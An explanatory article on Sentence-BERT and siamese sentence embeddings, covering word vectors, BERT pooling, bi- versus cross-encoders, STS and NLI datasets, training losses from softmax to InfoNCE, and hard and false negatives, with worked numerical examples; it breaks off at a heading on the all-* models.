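# Sentence-BERT and siamese sentence embeddings: how they are made, what they encode and where they mislead

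## Why a sentence needs its own vector

Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, built it by modifying BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. The list of numbers is called a sentence embedding, and the network that produces it is called an encoder. "Sentence" here means any short stretch of text. Once every text in a collection has an embedding, a computer can search the collection by meaning, sort it into groups or measure how similar two texts are, using only arithmetic on the stored numbers. Reimers and Gurevych released their code as a Python library, Sentence Transformers, whose manual, *SentenceTransformers Documentation*, now lists over 25,000 pretrained models.

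### From words to vectors

Language software long represented each word by its number in a vocabulary list, which doesn't show which words are alike. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) instead gave each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers learned from text. One of their two models predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words become directions in the space. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen".

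The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine between u and (−4, 3) is 0 because their dot product is 0, which means the vectors are at a right angle. The cosine between u and (6, 8) is exactly 1 because they point in the same direction and length does not affect the cosine. The minimum is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the formula is the same.

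Cosine similarity gives every coordinate equal weight. Reimers and Gurevych point out that a classifier trained on embeddings can give some coordinates more weight than others. An embedding may therefore encode a property of the sentence that a classifier can detect but that barely affects the cosine similarity.

The simplest sentence embedding is the average of the word vectors. It works better than one might expect, but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average because they contain the same words. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) called this "indifference to word order" an inherent limitation of word vectors, along with their inability to represent idiomatic phrases. For example, the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" can't be combined to get the airline. Each word also has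 only one vector, so "seal" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the closure on a jar.

### One vector per token

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removes the last of these problems. It first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with a vector that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers built around an operation called self-attention. For each token, self-attention computes a weight for every token in the input and mixes their information into that token's vector in proportion to the weights. After the 12 layers of the smaller BERT model, every token has a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the whole text and its word order, so the two uses of "seal" now get different vectors.

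The training needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to decide whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. A user can then fine-tune the network by briefly continuing its training on labelled examples of a particular task.

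BERT outputs one vector per token, so the number of vectors varies with the length of the sentence. Combining them into a single vector for the whole sentence is called pooling. The obvious method is to average them. Another is to take the vector of a special classification token that BERT places at the front of every input, though Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. Both methods were in common use by 2019, but Reimers and Gurevych found that both matched human judgements of similarity less well than averages of older, context-free word vectors.

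### The cost of comparing pairs

BERT was already good at comparing sentences, provided it received both at once. In this setup, called a cross-encoder, the two sentences form a single input with a separator token between them, self-attention runs across both, and a small output layer turns the result into a score. A cross-encoder does not produce a separate vector for each sentence that could be stored and reused, so each new pair needs a new pass through the whole network.

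That hardly matters for a handful of pairs, but a collection of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 49,995,000 for 10,000 sentences. Reimers and Gurevych put the time to find the most similar pair at about 65 hours on a V100, a high-end graphics processor of the period. They also estimate that matching one new question against the more than 40 million existing ones on Quora, a question-and-answer site, would take over 50 hours.

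A bi-encoder embeds each text separately, then compares the vectors. The same 10,000 sentences need 10,000 passes through the model, which take about 5 seconds, and computing the cosine similarities takes about a hundredth of a second more. It still makes almost 50 million comparisons, but each takes a few hundred multiplications instead of a pass through 12 layers. The gap widens as the collection grows. At 100,000 sentences, the cross-encoder would need roughly 6,500 hours, or nine months, while the bi-encoder would encode them all in under a minute. For the Quora case, an index that avoids checking every stored vector cuts the search to a few milliseconds.

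*Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy the bi-encoder loses in exchange for this speed. The systems had to pick the real next line of a conversation from a set of candidates. With 1,000 candidates on a graphics processor, the bi-encoder took 19 milliseconds and the cross-encoder took 2.6 seconds. With 100,000, the bi-encoder took 22 milliseconds and the cross-encoder an estimated 266 seconds. With 20 candidates per conversation, the bi-encoder chose correctly 81.7 per cent of the time and the cross-encoder 84.8 per cent. On technical-support chats with 100 candidates, they chose correctly 66.8 and 67.4 per cent of the time, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

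So the loss on these tasks was real but modest. It occurs because a bi-encoder fixes each text's vector before the comparison is known, so the vector must already contain any information a later comparison might need. A cross-encoder can use different features of a text depending on the other text, because every word of one can draw on every word of the other.

Humeau and colleagues proposed a compromise, the poly-encoder, which stores one vector per candidate but represents the incoming text with several. Reimers and Gurevych object that its score changes when the two texts are swapped, and that it still needs too many computationally heavy comparisons for clustering. For the same computational reason, the current Sentence Transformers documentation recommends a cross-encoder for a fixed list of, say, 100 pairs, and a bi-encoder for search and clustering.

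### Two kinds of labelled pairs

Researchers need human judgements both to train such encoders and to test them, and two kinds of data recur throughout this literature.

Semantic textual similarity, or STS, is graded on a scale. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the one that annotators used for a yearly competition, which runs from 0 for completely dissimilar sentences to 5 for sentences that mean the same. The pair "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrates a 2, the rating for sentences that are not equivalent but share some details. Similarity in this sense is narrower than relatedness, since "night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar. For most of the 2017 data, five crowdworkers rated each pair and the organisers took the average. The organisers also assembled the STS Benchmark from the English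 data of 2012 to 2017, and this set of 8,628 pairs became a standard test.

To score an encoder on STS, researchers usually compute the cosine for each pair and ask how well the cosines agree with the human ratings. The common measure is Spearman rank correlation. It replaces both sets of values by their ranks and, where there are no ties, equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 3, 2 and 0, and an encoder gives them cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The order is the same, so ρ is 1. If the two middle cosines change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ falls to 0.8. The attraction, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) puts it, is that the measure looks at rankings "instead of the actual scores". The same property means that a perfect ρ says nothing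 about the level of the cosines. In the example, a pair that people found wholly unlike still got 0.80.

High agreement on STS also needs to be compared with a baseline. Cer and colleagues included one that does not model meaning. It gives each sentence a vector with one coordinate per word, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, after machine translation where the two languages differ. Its cosines had an average correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings, while the best system in the competition reached 0.73. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves, so they are not directly comparable with Spearman figures.) Shared vocabulary alone predicts the ratings fairly well on this kind of data, so a respectable STS score is weak evidence that an encoder captures anything subtler.

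Natural language inference (NLI) assigns a pair of sentences a category instead of a degree: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 labelled pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A typical entailment pair is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport". When other workers relabelled about a tenth of the corpus, at least three of five labels agreed in 98 per cent of cases, but all five agreed in only 58 per cent.

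The captions also reduce ambiguity about what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event, so Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences of each pair to one scene. A contradiction in SNLI is therefore a false description of the same picture, often with the same people or animals in it. It is not obvious how close the vectors of such a pair should be.

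### Siamese networks before Sentence-BERT

The idea of encoding two inputs separately with one network is much older than BERT. *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994) describes a system for detecting forged signatures written on an electronic tablet. The system ran two signatures through two sub-networks with identical weights and took the cosine between the resulting feature vectors. Training pushed that cosine towards 1 for two genuine signatures of the same person, and towards −1 when one was a forgery. Because the weights are shared, a signature gets the same vector whichever sub-network encodes it, and the coordinates of both vectors mean the same thing.

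After training, only one half of the network had to run. The system compared the vector of a new signature with a stored summary of the signer's last six. The summary had to fit in 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card, and 38 numbers per vector were enough. At a threshold that caught 80 per cent of forgeries, the best network accepted 95.5 per cent of genuine signatures. Sentence-BERT would later save computation in the same way, by computing each vector once and storing it for later comparisons.

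The two encoders in a bi-encoder don't have to share weights, as they do in a siamese network. Humeau and colleagues started both encoders from the same weights but updated them separately in training, which makes sense when one encodes conversations and the other encodes replies. Shared weights are the natural choice for judging whether two sentences are alike, because neither sentence has a special role.

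In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) used the design to make general-purpose sentence embeddings, in a system called InferSent. A shared encoder turned each sentence of an SNLI pair into a vector. A classifier then predicted the NLI label from the two vectors, their element-wise product and the absolute difference between them. The encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the words one by one in both directions, and the sentence vector kept the largest value in each coordinate across the words. Conneau and colleagues chose not to let the two sentences interact before the classifier because they wanted vectors that would work on other tasks. On a range of such tasks, the vectors did better than those from Skip-Thought, an earlier encoder that learned from unlabelled text by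 predicting neighbouring sentences.

Conneau and colleagues also compared seven encoder designs and found that higher NLI accuracy did not always mean better results on other tasks. An encoder that averaged its word-level outputs had the lowest NLI accuracy, 78.2 per cent, but scored 83.1 on average when reused on other tasks. One that learned to focus on selected words reached 82.5 per cent on NLI but averaged only 82.1 on the other tasks. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the second encoder had specialised in the SNLI task.

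*Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name that moved to the transformer. The model sums the token vectors, corrects for sentence length and returns 512 numbers. Its training combined several tasks on text from Wikipedia, news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums with the labelled pairs of SNLI. A faster variant averages vectors for words and two-word sequences and passes the result through a small network. On the STS Benchmark, the transformer version reached a correlation of 0.78 and the averaging version 0.72, a fairly small loss given that the averaging version's computing time grows only in proportion to sentence length.

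By 2018, shared encoders, NLI training and transformers were all in use for sentence embeddings, but neural sentence encoders before Sentence-BERT began from random weights. (InferSent used ready-made word vectors, but its encoder had to learn how to combine them from scratch.) Reimers and Gurevych instead started with a network already trained on billions of words, added a pooling step, and fine-tuned two weight-sharing copies on labelled pairs. The fine-tuning took less than 20 minutes, and the resulting embeddings matched human similarity ratings better than those of InferSent or the Universal Sentence Encoder on nearly every test set they tried.

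## How Sentence-BERT is built and trained

Once trained, Sentence-BERT is BERT followed by a pooling step. During training, a temporary component computes an error from the vectors of labelled sentences. The form of this component depends on the labels. Reimers and Gurevych describe one version for categories, one for graded similarity ratings and one for groups of three sentences. They used the category version, with NLI labels, to train the models they compared with earlier encoders.

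### One pair through the network

The SNLI pair "A soccer game with multiple males playing." and "Some men are playing a sport." is labelled entailment. BERT splits the first sentence into its seven words and the full stop, then adds the classification token at the front and a separator token at the end, which makes ten tokens. The second sentence has nine. Each sentence passes through BERT's 12 layers separately, so the tokens of one don't influence those of the other. The first sentence comes out as ten vectors of 768 numbers and the second as nine.

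By default, the pooling step averages each sentence's token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, u for the first sentence and v for the second. Reimers and Gurevych also tried using the classification token's vector (CLS pooling) and taking the largest value in each coordinate across the tokens (max pooling).

A small classifier then predicts the NLI label. Its input is u, v and the absolute difference between them in each coordinate, written |u − v|. If u begins 0.2, 0.5 and v begins 0.3, 0.1, then |u − v| begins 0.1, 0.4. End to end, the three vectors make 2,304 numbers. The classifier multiplies them by a matrix of trainable weights, W, to get one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

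o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The correct label here is entailment, so the loss is about 0.41. It would be about 2.4 if the correct label were contradiction.

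Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It starts at the classifier and goes back through the pooling step into every layer of BERT. The optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The two "copies" of BERT are one set of weights used twice, so each weight gets a single adjustment that combines its effects on u and v. BERT has about 110 million weights and the classifier only 6,912, so nearly all the weights being trained are in BERT.

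Reimers and Gurevych trained on SNLI's 570,000 pairs and 430,000 from MultiNLI, a similar corpus covering several genres of written and spoken English. They went through the million pairs once, in batches of 16, for a total of 62,500 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose steadily to 0.00002 over the first tenth of training.

After NLI training, Sentence-BERT discards the classifier, including the matrix W and the difference vector. To compare two new sentences, it computes u and v and takes their cosine, which the NLI training did not use.

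This recipe dates from 2019, and few developers would now choose it for a general-purpose encoder. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) follow what they call the standard pipeline, which has two stages of contrastive training, the first with a batch size of 4,096 and the second with 512. As in Sentence-BERT, they average the token vectors and compare the resulting sentence vectors by cosine similarity.

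### Ratings and triplets

Where the labels are similarity ratings, the classifier is unnecessary. The regression objective takes the cosine of u and v and penalises its squared distance from the rating y:

loss = (cos(u, v) − y)²

The ratings must first be rescaled from 0–5 to 0–1. A pair that people rated 2 has a target of 0.4, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.16 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.01. A rating of 0 corresponds to a cosine of 0, not −1. Unlike the NLI objective, this one directly trains the cosine score that users later read, including how high or low it is. The objective is still used for specialised encoders. *MiqraBERT* (2026) applies it to finding parallel passages in the Hebrew Bible, with a target of 1 for parallel verses and 0 for others.

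The triplet objective suits data that only say which of two sentences is closer to a third. It needs an anchor sentence a, a positive sentence p that should be near the anchor, and a negative sentence n that should be further away. With s for the sentence vectors and ‖·‖ for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the loss is

max(‖s_a − s_p‖ − ‖s_a − s_n‖ + ε, 0)

The margin ε, which Reimers and Gurevych set to 1, is the amount by which the negative must be further from the anchor than the positive. Suppose the positive is at distance 2 from the anchor:

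| Distance to the negative | Calculation | Loss | Kind of triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 + 1 | 1.5 | hard: the negative is nearer than the positive |
| 2.4 | 2 − 2.4 + 1 | 0.6 | semi-hard: the order is right but the gap is too small |
| 3.5 | 2 − 3.5 + 1 = −0.5 | 0 | easy: the gap exceeds the margin |

The names in the last column come from *Losses*, the Sentence Transformers guide to training objectives. An easy triplet has no effect on the weights, so the network learns little from a dataset full of obviously unrelated negatives. The margin is in the same units as the vectors, so a sensible value depends on their length. The library's default is 5, with advice to tune it.

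Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which cosine ignores. Suppose the anchor is (2, 0), the positive is (2, 1.5) and the negative is (5, 0). The distances from the anchor are 1.5 to the positive and 3 to the negative, so the loss is 0. But the negative is closer by cosine, because it differs from the anchor only in length. Its cosine with the anchor is 1, compared with 0.8 for the positive. This conflict seems rare in practice. Reimers and Gurevych repeated their similarity tests with Euclidean and Manhattan distance in place of cosine, and the results stayed roughly the same.

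The Sentence-BERT paper also tests the triplet objective on sentences from Wikipedia. The anchor and the positive come from one section of an article, and the negative comes from another section of the same article. In one triplet about the broadcaster Alice Arnold, the anchor is "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988", the positive is "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012", and the negative is about Arnold's fondness for golf. The anchor and the positive hardly mean the same thing, so "similar" here means "likely to share a section". After one pass through about 1.8 million triplets, the base model put the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in 80 per cent of test triplets, which came from articles it had not seen. An earlier LSTM encoder trained for this task reached 74 per cent.

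### Why the classifier needs the difference

Reimers and Gurevych tested which inputs the NLI classifier needs. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The figures below are Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, between cosine similarities and human ratings on the STS Benchmark development set.

| Input to the classifier during training | Correlation |
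|---|---|
| u and v | 66.04 |
| absolute difference | 69.78 |
| element-wise product | 70.54 |
| u, v and product | 77.44 |
| difference and product | 78.37 |
| u, v, difference and product | 80.44 |
| u, v and difference | 80.78 |

Adding the difference |u − v| to the classifier's inputs u and v raises the correlation by almost 15 points, even though the cosine at test time uses only u and v. A single-layer classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of its inputs. When the inputs are only u and v, u contributes the same amount whatever v is, so the score cannot measure how alike the two vectors are. When |u − v| is included, a negative weight on one of its coordinates lowers the entailment score whenever the two vectors differ there, and the encoder can reduce the loss by bringing the vectors of entailment pairs closer together.

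In the blog post *CoSENT (1)*, the machine-learning researcher Jianlin Su (苏剑林, 2022) proposes a fuller explanation. Matching sentences usually share more words than non-matching ones, so their vectors start out closer together, and fine-tuning on the labels strengthens this tendency. The absolute value matters because the sign of a difference carries no information about its size. If matching pairs differ by −0.1 or 0.1 in some coordinate and the others by −0.9 or 0.9, no single cut-off separates the two groups. With absolute values, any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 does.

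On this account, including u and v also helps because the randomly initialised classifier weights on them push apart BERT's sentence vectors, which initially crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy). This part of the account is more speculative. It fits the jump from 69.78 to 80.78 when u and v are added to the difference, but it doesn't explain why adding the product instead achieves most of the same gain (78.37).

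The choice of pooling made little difference with NLI training, where mean pooling scored 80.78, the classification token 79.80 and max pooling 79.07. With the regression objective on STS data, mean pooling scored 87.44 and the classification token 86.62, but max pooling scored only 69.92. Reimers and Gurevych do not explain this drop, but they note that max pooling had worked better than mean pooling for InferSent. How well a pooling method works may therefore depend on the network and the loss.

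### A loss without a cosine

NLI training adjusts the vectors so that a classifier can predict the label from them. The classifier can weight the coordinates unequally, while cosine similarity can't, so the loss doesn't guarantee that pairs with more similar meanings get higher cosines. *Natural Language Inference*, by the Sentence Transformers library's developers, describes the relatively good embeddings from this loss as "rather coincidental".

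In *CoSENT*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch by fine-tuning BERT on NLI data and checking whether the cosines of held-out NLI pairs followed the order of the labels, with entailment as the most similar. The correlation was 55.52 with the softmax classifier and 76.60 with squared error on the cosine. The difference nearly disappeared when they trained and tested on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but only sometimes mean the same. The correlations there were 71.96 and 73.09, respectively.

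The mismatch also has little effect on scores in the usual STS tests. Huang and colleagues designed a loss that works directly on cosines and trains the model only to give higher cosines to pairs with higher labels. After NLI training, the model with this loss averaged 75.62 over seven STS test sets, compared with 74.89 for the original softmax version. With the large version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more pretraining, the new loss did slightly worse than softmax (76.03 against 76.68).

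The NLI ranking and an STS test may disagree because someone rating similarity might well score an SNLI contradiction pair as somewhat similar, since its sentences share a subject. A fairly high cosine for that pair is then an error on the NLI ranking but not on the STS test.

*DefSent* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2021) fine-tunes BERT to predict a dictionary headword from the pooled vector of its definition. The training uses no sentence pairs, difference vector or cosine, and only about 5 per cent as much data as Sentence-BERT. Its base model averaged 74.14 on the same seven STS tests, less than a point below Sentence-BERT. It seems that BERT already encodes much of what these tests measure, and that fine-tuning on NLI is only one way to make cosine similarity reflect it.

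Optimising the cosine directly also has problems. The non-matching pairs in labelled datasets are often hard negatives, sentences with different meanings but much the same words. 苏剑林 argues that forcing their cosines down to 0 or −1 is too strict, because the sentences are alike in some respects. Huang and colleagues tested this with a loss that stops penalising a non-matching pair once its cosine falls below a threshold. On PAWS, raising the threshold from −1, which never switches the penalty off, to 0.9 raised the correlation from 6.52 to 75.22. On the STS Benchmark, where fewer negatives are hard, the same change raised it only from 65.88 to 71.03.

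The softmax objective avoids this problem because it sets no target for the cosine, but the lack of a target creates another risk. 苏剑林 and Huang and colleagues warn that training can collapse, meaning the loss keeps falling while the correlation between cosines and labels gets worse. Anyone using this objective should therefore track the correlation on held-out pairs as well as the loss. Sentence Transformers now recommends Huang and colleagues' ranking loss over squared error for rated pairs, and a contrastive loss over softmax for NLI data.

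### How well the cosines matched human ratings

The main test in 2019 used no STS ratings for training. Reimers and Gurevych took the encoders trained on NLI labels, computed the cosine similarity of each sentence pair in seven datasets, and correlated the results with human ratings. The datasets came from the yearly STS competitions from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark, and SICK-R, a set of sentence pairs rated for relatedness. GloVe, in the table below, is a collection of context-free word vectors similar to those of Mikolov and colleagues.

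| Sentence vector | Average correlation over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| BERT, classification token | 29.19 |
| BERT, average of tokens | 54.81 |
| GloVe, average of words | 61.32 |
| InferSent | 65.01 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 |
| Sentence-BERT, base | 74.89 |
| Sentence-BERT, large | 76.55 |

One pass through the NLI pairs raised the score of the same BERT network, with the same averaging, by 20 points. Doubling the layers from 12 to 24 added less than two more points, and replacing BERT with RoBERTa made almost no difference, so the gain came mainly from the fine-tuning. Unmodified BERT scored low when its vectors were compared by cosine similarity, but its vectors did reasonably well as input to a trained classifier, so the low scores don't mean that they lack the relevant information.

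Sentence-BERT scored lower than the Universal Sentence Encoder on one of the seven tests, SICK-R, with 72.91 for the base model against 76.69. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that the Universal Sentence Encoder's more varied training data suited that dataset better. All seven tests concern sentence similarity. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural search methods, treats Sentence-BERT as the basic bi-encoder design but leaves out its scores because the original evaluation mostly did not test retrieval.

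Sentence-BERT produces better vectors than averaging word vectors does, but it takes longer. On a CPU, Sentence-BERT encoded 83 sentences per second, InferSent 137 and averaged GloVe 6,469. On a GPU, Sentence-BERT encoded 2,042 sentences per second, slightly more than InferSent's 1,876, when sentences of similar length were grouped together. Sentences in a batch must all have the same length, so the program pads shorter ones with dummy tokens, and grouping avoids most of this extra computation. Without grouping, Sentence-BERT encoded 1,378 sentences per second.

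### What separate encoding gives up

In a second test, Reimers and Gurevych trained both Sentence-BERT and the cross-encoder on STS ratings, which allowed a direct comparison. They used the 5,749 training pairs of the STS Benchmark, with and without training the models on NLI data first, and tested them on another 1,379 pairs. Each figure for the base models is an average over ten runs.

| Training data | Cross-encoder (BERT) | Bi-encoder (Sentence-BERT) |
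|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark only | 84.30 | 84.67 |
| NLI, then STS Benchmark | 88.33 | 85.35 |

With the STS ratings alone, the cross-encoder and bi-encoder scored about the same. Adding the NLI data improved the cross-encoder by four points but the bi-encoder by less than one, leaving a three-point gap. The large models show nearly the same gap, 88.77 against 86.10. According to the paper's abstract, the speed-up comes "while maintaining the accuracy from BERT", but this is true only for the first row. Even so, researchers still train models on NLI first and STS second. *TurkEmbed* (2025), a Turkish encoder, uses this order with newer losses.

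The cross-encoder has an advantage because it can compare the sentences word by word. The bi-encoder encodes each sentence separately, so for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", each vector has to record who bit whom strongly enough to lower the cosine, even though the words are the same. Reimers and Gurevych used this difference to explain why Sentence-BERT scored about 7 points lower than the cross-encoder on arguments about a topic absent from the training data.

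Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, examined such cases with PAWS pairs, chosen so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had equal word overlap. Deng measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Cosines from 19 ready-made encoders, much newer than Sentence-BERT, typically reached 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Deng then gave both sentences together to general language models and trained a linear classifier on the last token's vector. With models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier reached 0.90 to 0.96.

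One of Deng's controls is weaker than it looks. A linear classifier given the two separately computed vectors side by side stayed near chance, but, as with the (u, v) input in Sentence-BERT's training, it cannot score pairs by whether their vectors agree. A better control used the vectors' products and absolute differences, and it also stayed at or below 0.64. A small nonlinear network given the two vectors reached 0.72 to 0.75, so the distinction is partly recoverable from separate vectors. However, the network needed 49,000 training pairs, while the classifier on the joint reading needed 1,200.

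Fine-tuning can also make cosine similarity better at separating paraphrases from similarly worded sentences that differ in meaning. When Deng trained three bi-encoders on PAWS, their AUC rose to 0.87–0.93, but their correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. Cross-encoders read both texts together, but some ready-made ones, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, scored only 0.55–0.64 on the PAWS pairs, no better than the bi-encoders before PAWS training.

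The gap between bi-encoders and cross-encoders also appears in models larger than BERT. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product in two shops' catalogues. The comparison covered 1,215 fine-tuning runs on nine datasets, using models from one family with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The bi-encoders improved considerably with model size, which narrowed the gap, but the cross-encoders still performed better.

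## Training on a billion pairs, and what counts as similar

Sentence-BERT's classifier learned from about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled for the two NLI corpora. The web contains far more texts that already come in matching pairs, such as questions with answers or comments with replies, but nobody has labelled the pairs that don't match. Contrastive training works without those labels by taking a batch of matching pairs and treating every other combination of texts in the batch as a mismatch.

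### The rest of the batch as wrong answers

The standard form of this loss is InfoNCE, which Sentence Transformers lists as multiple negatives ranking loss. A batch holds n pairs, each made of an anchor a and its positive b. For anchor number i, the loss is

loss_i = −log( e^(cos(a_i, b_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(cos(a_i, b_j)/τ) )

where the sum runs over all n positives in the batch and the constant τ is the temperature. As in the NLI classifier, this is a softmax followed by a negative logarithm. But the model now chooses among n candidate texts instead of three labels, and its scores are cosines divided by τ. Like Sentence-BERT's regression objective, this loss trains the cosine directly.

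The library's default temperature is 0.05, which amounts to multiplying every cosine by 20. Suppose that a batch has three pairs with these cosines early in training:

| Anchor | "It's so sunny." | "He took the car to the office." | "She went shopping on foot." | Probability of the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's nice weather outside today." | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
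| "He drove to work." | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| "She walked to the store." | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

For "He drove to work", the scaled cosines are 2, 14 and 12, and the softmax gives the right match a probability of 0.88. "She walked to the store" is closer to the sentence about the car than to its own partner, so its loss is much higher. The loss for the batch is the average, 0.48. The weather sentence has the lowest loss, although the cosine with its partner is only 0.50, because its cosines with the other candidates are much lower. The loss depends only on the gaps between the cosines in a row, so adding 0.2 to all of them would leave it unchanged.

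The temperature determines how strongly training pushes each wrong candidate away. The push is proportional to the candidate's softmax probability. For "She walked to the store", the probability is 0.73 for the car sentence and 0.0002 for the sunny one, so nearly all the push applies to the more similar car sentence. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.26, so the push would be more even. Large batches also need a low temperature. With 1,024 candidates and a temperature of 1, the right text would get a probability of only 0.3 per cent even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were 0.

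With this method, a batch of 1,024 pairs yields more than a million mismatched combinations from only 2,048 passes through the encoder. Larger batches often produce a stronger model, according to Sentence Transformers, and the library includes a slower version of the loss for batches that otherwise wouldn't fit in memory.

### Hard negatives and false negatives

The encoder learns little from most random mismatches, just as it does from easy triplets, so developers add hard negatives. Sentence Transformers takes them from the NLI contradictions. For example, the anchor "A soccer game with multiple males playing" has the positive "Some men are playing a sport" and the hard negative "A group of men playing a baseball game". With one hard negative per pair, each anchor in a batch of n pairs has 2n candidates, because it is compared with all n positives and all n hard negatives.

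Some recent recipes give hard negatives extra weight. According to the Sentence Transformers documentation, the developers of EmbeddingGemma, an encoder Google released in 2025, added five times the cosine to each hard negative's score before the softmax. A hard negative with a cosine of 0.6 therefore has 3 added to its score, which multiplies its weight in the softmax sum by about 20.

The opposite problem is the false negative, a text that fits the anchor but that the loss treats as wrong. "Some men are playing a sport" is also true of a rugby match, so if a rugby caption is in the same batch, training pushes it away from a sentence it entails. The low temperature makes this worse because the push is strongest on the closest candidates. Even rare false negatives add up in large batches. If one random text in 10,000 would fit a given anchor, about a tenth of the anchors in a batch of 1,024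 have at least one false negative.

Removing repeated texts from the batch catches only exact duplicates. GISTEmbed also uses a second, already trained encoder as a guide. If the guide gives a supposed mismatch a higher similarity than the true pair, training ignores the mismatch. According to Sentence Transformers, this tends to give a stronger training signal, but running the guide takes extra compute. The guide's mistakes also affect training. If it overrates the similarity of sentences that share words, some of the most useful hard negatives will be discarded.

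The difficulty arises partly because the softmax assumes one right answer per anchor. A sigmoid loss instead treats each combination of texts as a separate yes-or-no decision, so several can be right. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses on an abstract retrieval problem in which a table specifies the documents relevant to each query. The sigmoid loss separated relevant from irrelevant documents with much shorter vectors. This result is about the loss, not language, but it suggests that InfoNCE, though a convenient standard, may not be the best choice.

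### Positives from dropout

Contrastive training can work without a dataset of sentence pairs. In *SimCSE* (2021), Gao, Yao and Chen passed each sentence through BERT twice and used the two outputs as a matching pair. The outputs differ because dropout, a routine training technique, sets a random tenth of the network's internal values to zero on each pass. The other sentences in the batch served as negatives. After training on a million sentences from Wikipedia, the base model averaged 76.3 on the seven STS tests where Sentence-BERT had scored 74.89 with a million human labels. When trained with NLI entailments as positives and contradictions as hard negatives, it averaged 81.6.

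Pairing a sentence with itself doesn't show the model which different sentences mean the same thing. The gain must come mostly from pushing unrelated sentences apart, so SimCSE, like DefSent, seems to bring out what BERT had already learned in pretraining. The contrastive tension method also pairs identical sentences, but passes them through two separate copies of the encoder, whose weights come to differ during training.

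### The all-* models

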